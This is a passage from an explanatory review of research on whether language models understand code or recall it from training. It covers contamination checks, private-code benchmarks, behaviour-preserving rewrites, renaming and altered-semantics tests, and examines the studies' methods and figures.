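Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models learned these kinds of bugs well enough to generalise, but offer another possible explanation, that a model that has seen an item very many times may tolerate small changes to it and fail only on larger ones. High sensitivity is also ambiguous, because a model that fails on altered items may have memorised the originals or may simply lack the relevant knowledge. The formula gives low sensitivity to a model that does badly at every level, because its score has little room to fall.

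Djiré and colleagues list two of their test datasets, APPS and CodeContest, among StarCoder's training data, which allows a partial check on the method. StarCoder's high score on APPS fits that listing, but it had no comparably high score on CodeContest. The low scores on Defects4J and CVEFixes therefore don't show that those datasets were absent from the models' training data, or that the models had learned to find bugs.

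### Tests on code that was never public

Much of this checking is unnecessary when the code is private. JetBrains, which makes programming tools and the language Kotlin, released a benchmark in late 2026. According to *The Kotlin Benchmark*, 70 of its tasks come from public projects and 30 from the company's private ones. Agents can run code, have 30 minutes for each task and attempt each one three times. JetBrains (2026) gives overall scores as of 20 November, and Antipov (2026), in *Думали, чем дороже ИИ, тем лучше он пишет код?*, reports separate results for some of the agents. In the table, the public scores of the last two models are calculated from their overall and private scores.

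| Model, with high reasoning effort | Public tasks (%) | Private tasks (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.2 | 44.4 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.8 | 53.3 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.4 | 58.9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.8 | 60.0 | 4 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash lost almost no accuracy on the private tasks, while the two models with the best public scores fell far behind it. Familiarity with the public projects might explain this. The private tasks could also be hard, since the best score on them was 60%, but difficulty should have lowered all four models' accuracy considerably, so it doesn't easily explain the gap on its own. Antipov reports that JetBrains considers familiarity a possible explanation and plans to check whether models reproduced fixes they remembered.

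The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. All the private tasks concern server software, compared with 20 of the 70 public ones, and some models may be weaker at that work. Agents had internet access on the private tasks but not on the public ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 21 minutes per task on average, so the time limit may have lowered its public score. With only 30 private tasks, luck also affects the results: Fable 5.1 succeeded in 40 of 90 private attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 54. Comparing only the server tasks from each set, with the same internet access, would remove the differences in task type and access. For now, the uneven drops only suggest that familiarity helped some models.

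A low score on private code with no public counterpart shows even less about familiarity. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that in September, Fable 5.1 solved 38.8% of tasks from private company software and GPT-6 Astra solved 33.8%. There were only ten tasks, and they were demanding. In one, the agent must correct the tax on every invoice a service issues, which involves two outside tax services and different rules for each business. Engineers who had never seen that software might find it hard too.

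### Real skill behind a contaminated score

Contamination can raise a model's score without being the source of most of it. Suppose that a model scores S, remembers the answers to a share r of the tasks, and would have failed all of those without its memory. Its success rate on the remaining tasks is then

(S − r) / (1 − r)

If a model scores 80% and remembers 18% of the answers, its estimated skill is 76%. If it remembers 65%, the estimate falls to 43%. The two recall figures come from Chen, Yang and colleagues, and both estimates assume that the model got every remembered task right only by recalling the answer.

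Private tests also show that some improvement is real. In an August 2026 interview, Anthropic's *Securing the frontier*, a JetBrains executive reported that Claude Fable 5 solved 44.3% of the Python tasks in JetBrains' private tests, up from 28.2% for Opus 4.8. The newer model solved 18 tasks that the older one missed, but failed 2 that the older one had solved. Anthropic makes both models and published the interview on its own site, so it had a reason to choose a favourable example. Still, memorising public benchmark answers can't easily explain a gain on private code.

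It is also a mistake to treat a high score on a clean test as proof of comprehension. A contest problem written yesterday may still call for binary search, and a private company's software may contain its own copy of Euclid's algorithm. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates, as one would expect if they use more common methods. Using a scarce programming language reduces the chance of exact copies, but a familiar algorithm can appear in any language. A release date can show that nobody had published the question before, but not that the program in the answer is new.

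## Do answers hold when names, layout or inputs change?

Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour, or asking about new inputs, tests whether a model's answers depend on having seen that program before. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, accuracy typically fell by 2 to 20 percentage points for models that answered without reasoning at length, and by a few points or not at all for most reasoning models. Some much larger drops reported for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 probably have other causes.

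### Rewrites that leave behaviour alone

A semantics-preserving transformation is a rewrite that changes a program's text but not its behaviour on any input. Obfuscation is the kind that aims to remove or distort helpful cues such as names. These are the common ones:

| Transformation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `total += n` | `var1 += var2` |
| Operand swap | `n % 2 == 0` | `0 == n % 2` |
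| Block swap | `if n > 0: up()` `else: down()` | `if not n > 0: down()` `else: up()` |
| For/while exchange | `for n in nums: total += n` | `i = 0`, then `while i < len(nums): total += nums[i]; i += 1` |
| Dead code | `return total` | `if False: total = 0`, then `return total` |
| Misleading name | `def add_all(nums)` | `def find_max(nums)` |

A misleading name can cause a model that relies on template recognition to answer wrongly. The other rewrites only remove cues or add clutter, so a model could keep a steady score on them by recognising the routine from its structure.

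Researchers cannot test a rewritten program on every possible input, so they use weaker checks. Spiess and colleagues ran each rewritten program on its original input and compared the outputs, which is enough for output prediction because the question concerns only that input. Rewrites used as training data need a stricter check. *Improving Code Understanding in Large Language Models through Concept-Aware Consistency Learning* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2025) accepts a rewrite without running it if its control-flow graph, a map of which statements can follow which, is unchanged. If that comparison ignores what the statements contain, the QuixBugs function would pass as equivalent to Euclid's algorithm, since both branch in the same way.

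*CODEMORPH* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects 26 methods for rewriting programs in five languages. Eleven are general, such as renaming variables or adding loops that never run. Six change conditions, three change arithmetic, two change loops, two change logical expressions, and two move part of a function into a new function. A language model applies the methods one after another, and three other models vote on whether the program still behaves the same. People then checked the results and still found four faulty rewrites among 20 Java files.

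Rao and colleagues tried the rewrites on StarCoder, an older open model, using files from its training data. A single rewrite made little difference, and StarCoder still filled in missing code correctly in about 94% of 52 trials. On 20 Python files, long chains of randomly chosen rewrites lowered its accuracy at restoring one missing line from 80% to 60%. Accuracy fell to 35% when the system favoured rewrites that made the text less similar to the original. These results are consistent with StarCoder remembering its training files. But the experiment included no files that StarCoder had never seen, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the rewritten code being harder to complete.

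### Taking away the names

In *When Names Disappear* (October 2025), Le and colleagues changed only the names in a program, in four ways:

1. Placeholders, such as `class1`, `method1` and `var1`.
2. Look-alike names, such as long strings of ones.
3. Terms from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd`.
4. Misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

They tested output prediction on 37 Python classes and on 96 solutions to contest problems from LiveCodeBench, choosing programs with many branches. The models wrote out their steps but could not run code. These are the percentages of correct answers on the contest solutions, averaged over five attempts:

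| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated terms | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Misleading names lowered scores the least, by 3 points on average, compared with 7 for placeholders and 14 for look-alikes. They should have lowered scores the most if the models chose a template by its name and answered from that. On the 37 classes, misleading names and placeholders each lowered scores by about 4 points. The models seem to have benefited from readable names without relying on everything the names implied. With 96 programs, a difference of 3 points is only about three programs, so the small gaps in the table mean little.

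Names mattered much more when the models summarised code. GPT-4o's score for summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 after renaming, and the other three models lost between 11 and 20 points. GPT-4o identified the game from the original code for the Minesweeper class, but it described the renamed version line by line.

This is weak evidence against comprehension, because renaming removes information that a summary needs. The judge, itself GPT-4o, compared each summary with a reference that states the program's purpose, and an accurate description of the code's behavior can miss that purpose. Summary scores changed far less on the contest solutions, where names are typically only about two characters long. Those changes ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 1.

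Le and colleagues also looked for remembered answers. They had GPT-4o write new inputs that should change the output, then counted how often a model still gave the old output. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs. On the contest solutions, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick the counts were 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output.

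The old answers became rarer with look-alike names, even though those names made GPT-4o less accurate overall. This suggests that a familiar name sometimes led the model to a remembered answer. Some of the old answers could still be ordinary slips, because a model that overlooks the only changed item in an input will arrive at the old output. But slips should be at least as common with look-alike names, so they don't explain the drop. The counts are small, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model that was not trained to reason at length.

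### False comments and room to reason

A larger test covers more kinds of change. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, gave 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 the 800 functions in CRUXEval and 479 output questions from LiveCodeBench. They renamed everything with placeholders, made conditions more roundabout and added code that has no effect. They also inserted false comments, false messages in print statements, and false hints about the program's result. This table shows the average loss in percentage points when the models answered directly:

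| Change | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Roundabout conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Code with no effect | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three of these together | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False printed messages | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| False hints about the result | 7.1 | 17.8 |

In the first row, replacing names with placeholders lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by under 2 points on CRUXEval and by nearly 17 on LiveCodeBench. Every CRUXEval function is already called `f`, so renaming removes little information, while LiveCodeBench functions have names that describe the problem. The larger drop on LiveCodeBench suggests that the model was using those names, because placeholders that were just hard to keep track of should have caused trouble in both sets. The LiveCodeBench programs are also more complex, which could explain part of the gap.

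Most of these losses shrank when the models reasoned before answering. GPT-4o lost about 20% of its original score to the three combined code changes when it answered directly, but only 5% when it wrote out its steps. Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and none lost more than 2 points to the same changes. They used more tokens to do so. On LiveCodeBench, o3-mini at high effort went from 1,084 reasoning tokens per question to 2,632.

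This result is hard to reconcile with the template view. If the models had been answering from remembered programs, longer reasoning should not have helped once the cues were removed. Instead, it let them recover almost all of their accuracy from the code itself. The view could still hold as a claim about habit, that models use templates when they answer quickly and follow the code only when they have time to reason.

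When a comment gave a plausible but wrong hint about the output, o3-mini at high effort fell from 100% to about 72% on LiveCodeBench, while DeepSeek-R1 lost less than 1 point. QwQ-32B lost only 1 point, but it produced more than 32,000 tokens on 4 of the 479 questions. In one of these, it computed the right output, doubted it because of the hint, rechecked it repeatedly and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times. These models could compute the answer but had difficulty deciding what to do when a comment contradicted it.

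### A 70-point drop and how it was counted

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) report the most striking figures. They tested nine models and later extended the study to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Besides renaming and swaps, they unrolled loops by copying the last one or two passes of a loop and placing them after it. Most models got several more tries after a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench programs that five of the models got right. The last column gives the unrolled score as a share of the original score.

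| Model | Original | Renamed | For to while | Blocks swapped | Unrolled | Unrolled ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 33.2 | 38.0 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 10.9 | 33% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.5 | 54.7 | 37.8 | 33.2 | 15.4 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6 | 76.6 | 49.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 72.4 | 78.3 | 29.0 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 71.4 | 29.6 | 30% |

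Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that the models lack "true semantic understanding", but the last column suggests a simpler explanation. If unrolled loops were hard to follow, weak models should have lost a larger share of their accuracy than strong ones. But CodeGemma and Gemini 3 both kept about 30%, and all nine models kept between about 24% and 33% across both benchmarks.

This would happen if only about 30% of the programs had a loop suitable for unrolling and the rest counted as failures. Many CRUXEval functions, such as the one that strips letters from a string, have no loop. If this explanation is right, the highest possible score was about 30%, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 both came close to it. The same problem would affect the for/while and block-swap columns, but less severely, because more programs contain a loop or an `else`.

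Renaming applies to every program, so it avoids this problem. But Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made up to two versions of each program and counted the distinct programs a model answered correctly, which may have given the model two chances at the same program. That could explain why renaming *raised* the scores of eight of the nine models.

Gemini 3 is the exception, losing 32 points to renaming in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study. Spiess and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro lost less than 1 point when they renamed the variables in CRUXEval. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used random strings such as `eAJMfVcq` as the new names, while Spiess and colleagues used common names from popular projects. But Gemini's scores differed even on the original CRUXEval, at 77% in one study and 99% in the other, so part of the difference must come from how they ran the model.

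Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had experienced programmers read the explanations behind correct answers on the original LiveCodeBench programs. The programmers judged the reasoning flawed in 55% of these cases for Llama 3.2 3B, 10% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. They may have been too lenient with the weaker models. In one answer they accepted, Llama 3.2 had to count the whole numbers from 1 to 3 and from 5 to 8. It listed only six numbers (1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8) but still gave the correct answer, seven.

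### Ten new inputs for every program

A program can be tested on new inputs without changing its text. Spiess and colleagues altered the inputs in CRUXEval while keeping their types, then ran the programs to get the right outputs. They kept the 684 functions for which they could make ten new inputs that ran without errors. They also rewrote the code in two ways, one by renaming and the other by a mixture of operand swaps, block swaps, for/while exchanges and dead code. They then repeated the input test with the longer prompt that asks about types and errors. No model could run code. The figures are percentages of correct answers and date from 2026.

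| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, inputs and prompt | 99.1 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| New inputs | 79.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Rewritten code | 76.4 | 87.9 | 95.8 |
| Renamed code | 75.8 | 93.9 | 98.4 |
| Longer prompt, original inputs | 76.2 | 97.1 | 99.4 |
| Longer prompt, new inputs | 76.0 | 96.9 | 99.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro's results are good evidence of comprehension. Remembered answers would not help with new inputs, and few of these functions are canonical programs. Its small drop in accuracy on rewritten code is statistically significant, but 95.8% is still high for programs whose text it is unlikely to have seen. Smaller open models were less accurate but also fairly steady. For example, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 64.9% to 62.9% on new inputs.

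Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model is reliable on any particular program. Program-level strict robustness (PSR), here the share of programs for which the model gets all ten new outputs right, is a better indicator.

GPT-5.2 was right on 79.6% of the new inputs. If its errors had been independent, with the same chance of a slip on every input, its PSR would have been

0.796¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

or about 10%. If all its errors had fallen on programs that it got wrong every time, its PSR would have been 79.6%. The actual figure was 56.1%, so the errors cluster by program. GPT-5.2 made at least one mistake on about 300 of the 684 functions, and on those it was wrong for an average of 4.6 inputs out of ten.

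Spiess and colleagues argue that a model that understands a program should get every output right. By that standard, which PSR measures, GPT-5.2 understood 56% of the functions. On the other 44%, it got slightly more than half of the outputs right. It may have had the right general idea of those functions but mishandled a detail that matters only for some inputs, or it may have understood them but slipped often because the calculations were long. PSR can't distinguish between these explanations. It also falls as the number of inputs per function grows. A model that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has a PSR of 90% with ten inputs but only 37% with a hundred.

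The other models' errors cluster too. If errors were independent, Gemini 3 Pro's PSR would have been about 94%, but it was 97.2%. GPT-5 Nano's would have been about 71%, but it was 82.8%. The gap was largest for the small DeepSeek model, which had a PSR of 29.7% when independent errors would have given 1%. Some functions are harder than others, so clustering is normal and isn't a sign of template recognition.

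### GPT-5.2: remembered answers or missing reasoning?

GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 20 points on new inputs with the shorter prompt, but not with the longer one. With the longer prompt, it scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones (bottom two rows of the table). Memorisation of the benchmark could explain the drop, but it doesn't easily explain why the drop disappeared. The 99.1% in the first condition still needs explaining, since GPT-5.2 scored between 75% and 80% in all the others.

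One likely reason for the lower level is that the model wasn't reasoning. Spiess and colleagues ran it at its default settings, to match how many developers use it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* and its model page, *GPT-5.2*, list the default reasoning effort as "none". The researchers also told the model in both prompts not to output extra information, so it had little opportunity to work through the code in its answer either.

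Skipping intermediate steps can lead a model to a wrong answer. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study, GPT-5.2 had to find the largest product of any group of numbers from −4, −5 and −4. It answered 80, then calculated the product of all three numbers as −80 in its explanation. When told that its answer was wrong, it gave the right one, 20. In the October 2026 tests of longer programs, minimal reasoning lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by more than twice as much as new inputs lowered GPT-5.2's.

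The reasoning setting may also explain why GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, did better than GPT-5.2. Spiess and colleagues suggest that compressing the model made it generalise better. A simpler explanation may be that Nano was reasoning. OpenAI's guide groups Nano with GPT-5.2 at higher reasoning effort, because neither supports certain options that GPT-5.2 supports only when reasoning is off.

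Missing reasoning can't explain the 99.1%, however, since GPT-5.2 apparently ran at the same setting there. Memory could. Suppose that the model remembers a share r of the original answers and gets the rest right 79.6% of the time, as it does on new inputs. To score 99.1%, it needs

r = (0.991 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796) ≈ 0.96

So the model would need to have memorized about 96% of the answers. That is a lot, but CRUXEval is public and has only 800 items. The model would also have to fail to recall those answers whenever the names, the layout or the prompt changed. This is possible, because the standard prompt is public too, and a model could have been trained on it together with the items.

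Other results make such extensive memory less certain. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's version of the test, GPT-5.2 had several tries at each item but scored only 86.0% on the original CRUXEval functions and 87.0% after renaming. If the model remembered nearly all the answers, this third prompt must also have kept it from recalling many of them. An unnoticed difference between runs, such as the model writing out its steps in the first condition but not in the others, would produce the same pattern without any memory.

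Memory of the benchmark is still the most natural explanation for GPT-5.2's high score, and a lack of reasoning for its lower ones. Two checks would test this. If GPT-5.2 remembers the answers, many of its mistakes on new inputs should be the outputs for the original inputs, as Le and colleagues found for GPT-4o. If it did badly because it wasn't reasoning, running it at high effort should bring its scores in all six conditions close to Gemini's. Until these checks are done, the 20-point drop is weak evidence about what GPT-5.2 can work out when it has room to reason.

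### What a drop in accuracy has to exclude

Before anyone attributes a drop to lost familiarity, they need to exclude four other causes.

The first problem is that these changes can make the task longer. Dead code gives a model more to read, a `while` loop adds a counter to track, and an altered input can make a program run longer. Average accuracy across the 14 models that Spiess and colleagues tested was 58.5% on runs with at most one decision and 33.7% on runs with more than 27. They warn that their new inputs may tend to be longer than the originals. A fair comparison would match the inputs by length and by the number of steps the program takes on them.

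Tokenisation, the way a model splits text into tokens, may also explain a drop in performance after renaming. A common name such as `count` may be a single token, while `eAJMfVcq` probably becomes several meaningless pieces that the model has to copy exactly each time and may get wrong. Researchers can avoid this by choosing ordinary words as the new names, as Spiess and colleagues did.

Prompt wording can affect accuracy more than any rewrite of the code. When Spiess and colleagues added one example and an instruction to report errors, GPT-5.2's accuracy on runs that end in an error rose from 15% to 81%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 49% to 98%. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 identified none of the 36 runs that never finished, while Gemini 3 Pro identified 64% of them.

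Reasoning effort affects both a model's overall accuracy and how much accuracy it loses when code is rewritten. Rewritten code usually takes more reasoning, so a fixed token limit can cut off more answers on the rewritten version than on the original. Lam and colleagues, for example, allowed most models 2,000 tokens for step-by-step answers. Reporting how many answers hit the limit on each version would show whether this happened.

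Making the same changes to programs written after the model's training ended provides a comparison that helps with all four problems. Chen, Yang and colleagues did this for software repair. The output-prediction tests of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 described here lack that comparison because they used benchmarks from 2024.

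## Do answers follow when familiar code is given a new meaning?

Unlike a rewrite that preserves behaviour, a changed-meaning test makes an answer from memory wrong, because the code looks familiar but the program or the rules of its language have changed. In the largest such test, most models from 2024 and 2025 seem to have kept using the old meanings of symbols such as `+`, even though the prompt contained the new rules. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the new rules almost perfectly on short programs, but much less reliably on very long ones.

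### Errors that memory predicts

When a program's output p(x) differs from the output t(x) of the remembered program it resembles, a model can give either of these or some other wrong answer. A model that just finds the question hard should make many different errors. A model that relies on memory should keep giving t(x). The most informative figure is therefore

(wrong answers equal to t(x)) / (all wrong answers)

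Suppose a model gets 60 questions wrong. If 54 of those answers (90%) would be right under the code's old meaning, difficulty alone can't easily explain the errors. If only 6 would be, difficulty is the better explanation. This count works for misleading names only if the name suggests one particular output.

Few studies report this figure. Most report only how far accuracy falls and use other controls to separate the effects of memory and difficulty.

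### Python that counts from one

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave models 11 kinds of task under both the usual rules and altered ones, such as addition in base 9 or chess with the knights and bishops swapped. For code, they invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list or the characters in a text from 1 instead of 0. For example, `"qrstu"[4]` is u in Python but t in ThonPy.

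The researchers used 150 programs from HumanEval. They deleted each program's description and renamed each function to `function`, because the descriptions and names no longer matched what the programs did. They scored only the 113 of 969 available tests whose answers differed between the two languages. A model that ignored the new rule could have scored 88% on the full set.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4, writing out its steps, got 73.5% of the 113 answers right under Python's rules and 24.8% under ThonPy's. GPT-3.5 fell from 54.0% to 10.6%, and an early version of Claude from 36.3% to 6.2%.

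A model could fail this test because it missed the instruction to count from one. To check, Wu and colleagues also asked one-line questions like the one about "qrstu". GPT-4 got 90.9% of these right. GPT-3.5 got only 25.9% and Claude 37.3%, so these two may have scored low on whole programs only because they missed the new rule.

GPT-4 had mostly grasped the new rule, but occasional lapses into Python's usual numbering could still explain its low score. If a model applies the rule correctly 90.9% of the time, its chance of getting through k uses without a lapse is 0.909ᵏ. GPT-4 kept about a third of its original accuracy, which corresponds to about 11 uses per program. A short loop over a list can easily look up that many items.

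On 53 tasks whose standard solutions fail in ThonPy, GPT-4 wrote a correct program on the first try 40.5% of the time in ThonPy, compared with 82.5% in Python. Given ten tries, it solved 64.9% of the tasks in ThonPy at least once.

The addition tests suggest that familiarity, as well as difficulty, affected GPT-4's accuracy. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which are common in computing, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, which are closer to base 10. Sixteen worked examples raised its base-9 score to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same model can both reason and recite.

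### The same choice with its condition reversed

A program can also look familiar up to a point where the usual next line would be wrong. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, tested this with unfinished programs. One of them finds the largest total along a path through a triangle of numbers. At each position it compares the two totals below and adds the larger one. With shorter names, the comparison looks like this:

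| | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Condition shown to the model | `if left > right:` | `if left <= right:` |
| Right next line | `total += left` | `total += right` |
| Right line after `else:` | `total += right` | `total += left` |

StarCoder continued both versions with the lines that suit the original, as a model relying on memory would. After the reversed condition, those lines add the smaller number each time, so the program wrongly finds the smallest total.

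The study tested ten models, including versions of Llama 2 and PaLM 2, none of them reasoning models. Its main measure is the share of tasks on which changing the given code turned success into failure or failure into success, excluding tasks the model failed both times. Reversing a condition had this effect on 16 to 25% of tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, and on 26 to 33% of harder contest tasks. Reordering independent statements, which does not change the correct continuation, had this effect on only 5 to 13% of tasks.

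Replacing variable names with random strings affected 12 to 25% of the easier tasks, about as many as reversing a condition did, so the models were sensitive to many kinds of change. The measure counts improvements as well as losses. On the contest tasks, reversing a condition had the larger effect for every model.

Hooda and colleagues found stronger evidence of memory when they looked at how common each comparison symbol was in StarCoder's training data, where `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered StarCoder's success rate by 16.9%, while the opposite replacement lowered it by only 1.5%. In the other two pairs, success also fell more when the rarer symbol replaced the more common one. If reversed conditions were hard only because they required more reasoning, the direction of the replacement should not have mattered so much, although three pairs are a small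 sample.

### A language in which plus means minus

Thimmaiah and colleagues changed the rules of the language itself. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a small version of the language C with whole numbers, conditions and loops. The prompt tells the model to act as an interpreter, the software that runs a program, and gives it the full formal rules. Each rule describes one step of a computation. The rule for addition, slightly simplified, is:

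⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃, where v₃ = v₁ + v₂

Here σ is the program's state, and the arrow means that the expression on the left turns into the value on the right. In the altered language, the rule has the same form but ends with v₃ = v₁ − v₂, so the symbol `+` now subtracts. The researchers also made `-` add, and swapped `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `<=` with `>=`, `==` with `!=`, and the symbols for "and" and "or".

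Here is a three-line program under both sets of rules:

| Line | Value under the usual rules | Value under the swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 6` | 6 | 6 |
| `y = x + 2` | 8 | 4 |
| `z = y * 2` | 16 | 2 |

A wrong answer shows which rule the reader forgot. A reader who ignores the new rules gets 16 for z, one who remembers only that `+` has changed gets 8, and one who remembers only that `*` has changed gets 4.

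Another version of the language replaces the operators and keywords with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that rarely appears in models' training data. A rule in the prompt might define one of these letters as addition. The three-line program would still give 8 and 16, but a reader would have to use the rules to work that out.

This version is a control. The model must work from unfamiliar rules, but the letters have no old meaning to mislead it. If performance drops more with swapped operators, the old meanings are the likely cause.

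The table gives the percentage of programs for which a model got the final value of every variable right. The 162 programs are solutions to public programming problems that the researchers adapted by hand. They typically have 19 lines, and random strings replace the helpful variable names. All the models in the table except Llama are reasoning models.

| Model | No rules supplied | Usual rules | Rare letters | Swapped operators |
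|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 84 | 95 | 77 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, writing out steps | 75 | 77 | 48 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly | 32 | 25 | 12 | 5 |

Thimmaiah and colleagues summarise their results as accuracy of up to 90% under the usual rules, with drops of as much as 40 to 60 points when meanings change or programs become more complex. Some drops in the table are larger. The DeepSeek model lost 18 points with rare letters and another 74 with swapped operators, so difficulty with unfamiliar rules explains only a small part of its loss.

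Writing out the steps raised Llama's accuracy from 25% to 77% under the usual rules, but with swapped operators its accuracy fell from 5% to 2%. If Llama's errors with swapped operators had been slips in applying the new rules, writing out the steps should have reduced them.

### Did the models use the old meanings?

These accuracy figures don't separate answers that follow the code's old meaning from other errors. But Thimmaiah and colleagues also report the percentage of individual variables that each model got right, which gives a clue about the kind of error.

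Under the usual rules, GPT-4o-mini, answering directly, got 61% of the variables right and QwQ 32B got 100%. With swapped operators, both got 38%. In the benchmark, 12 combinations of model and prompting style got fewer than 10% of the swapped programs fully right. Eleven of them got between 28% and 38% of the variables in those programs right, however well they had done under the usual rules.

This is what would happen if the models were all using the old meanings. They would all get the same variables right, namely those whose final values are the same under both sets of rules, such as x in the three-line program. If the models had been trying to use the new rules but making mistakes, the stronger ones should have got more variables right. Researchers could easily get better evidence by running each program under the usual rules and counting how many of a model's wrong answers match the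 results.

Even if every wrong answer matched the one the code would give under its usual meaning, the models might still have followed the programs line by line. A reader who traces every step but treats `+` as addition gives the same answers as one who recognises the whole routine. Neither has understood the program, because comprehension requires using the rules of the language. The test shows that models keep to the usual meanings of single operators, but it is much weaker evidence that they recall whole canonical programs.

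Programmers would probably make mistakes too if `+` suddenly meant subtraction, but neither this study nor the ThonPy one tested people. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people could adapt given enough time. Such changes do occur in real software, because languages such as Python and C++ let programmers redefine what an operator does for their own data types.

The control is imperfect because swapping operators changes what the programs compute, while using rare letters does not. The swapped programs might therefore be harder to follow for reasons unrelated to memory. That seems unlikely to explain such large losses, because many of the swapped programs should take fewer steps. For example, a loop that starts because i is less than n will usually not start at all when `<` means "greater than". Writing the swapped programs in rare letters would give a cleaner comparison, because it would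 remove the misleading symbols without changing what those programs compute.

### Choosing rules and writing full traces

A model might know which rule comes next and still calculate the wrong value, so Thimmaiah and colleagues tested rule choice separately. They gave a model one statement and the state before it, and asked it to list, in order, the rules needed to run the statement. They simplified the statements so that the model did not have to keep track of changing variables. In a third test, the model had to write a program's full execution trace, including the rule and the value of every variable at each step. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

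| Model | Rule choice, usual | Rule choice, swapped | Full trace, usual | Full trace, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 96 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 81 | 17 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 72 | 5 | 3 |
| QwQ 32B | 49 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 47 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, writing out steps | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the operators lowered QwQ's accuracy on final values from 98% to 7% but hardly affected its choice of rules. QwQ apparently found the rule for `+` in the prompt about as well as before, but then added instead of subtracting. The rule-choice test may also be easier to pass without using the new meanings, because a model can often match a symbol in the program to the same symbol in the list of rules.

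The best score on full traces was 35%, and every model missing from the table scored zero. This test is very strict. The median program takes 20 steps, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would produce a perfect 20-step trace only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36% of the time. The low scores therefore show that models can't reliably write a complete trace in this format, but they are compatible with high accuracy at each step. They also reveal little about the pull of old meanings, because the scores were already low under the usual rules.

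### Notation, prompt length and tokens

To check whether the models failed because they couldn't read the formal rules, the researchers asked them to match rules with plain English descriptions in five-option multiple-choice questions. Most models scored close to 100%, whether the rules were usual, swapped or written with rare letters.

The style of the rules affected scores. The results above come from 78 small-step rules, which break each computation into very small steps. The researchers also defined the same language with 36 broader rules in a notation called K. With operators swapped, QwQ scored 71% with the K rules and only 7% with the small-step rules. o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, scoring 63% compared with 41% for K.

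QwQ could therefore override the old meanings in most of these programs, but whether it did depended on how the rules were written. This fits the weaker form of the template view, that reliance on familiar patterns is a habit.

Prompt length can't explain the losses with swapped operators, because the programs contain the same text as before and the rules differ only in which operation each symbol stands for. Rare letters do lengthen the programs, from a median of 81 tokens to 142, because a tokeniser may split each letter into several tokens.

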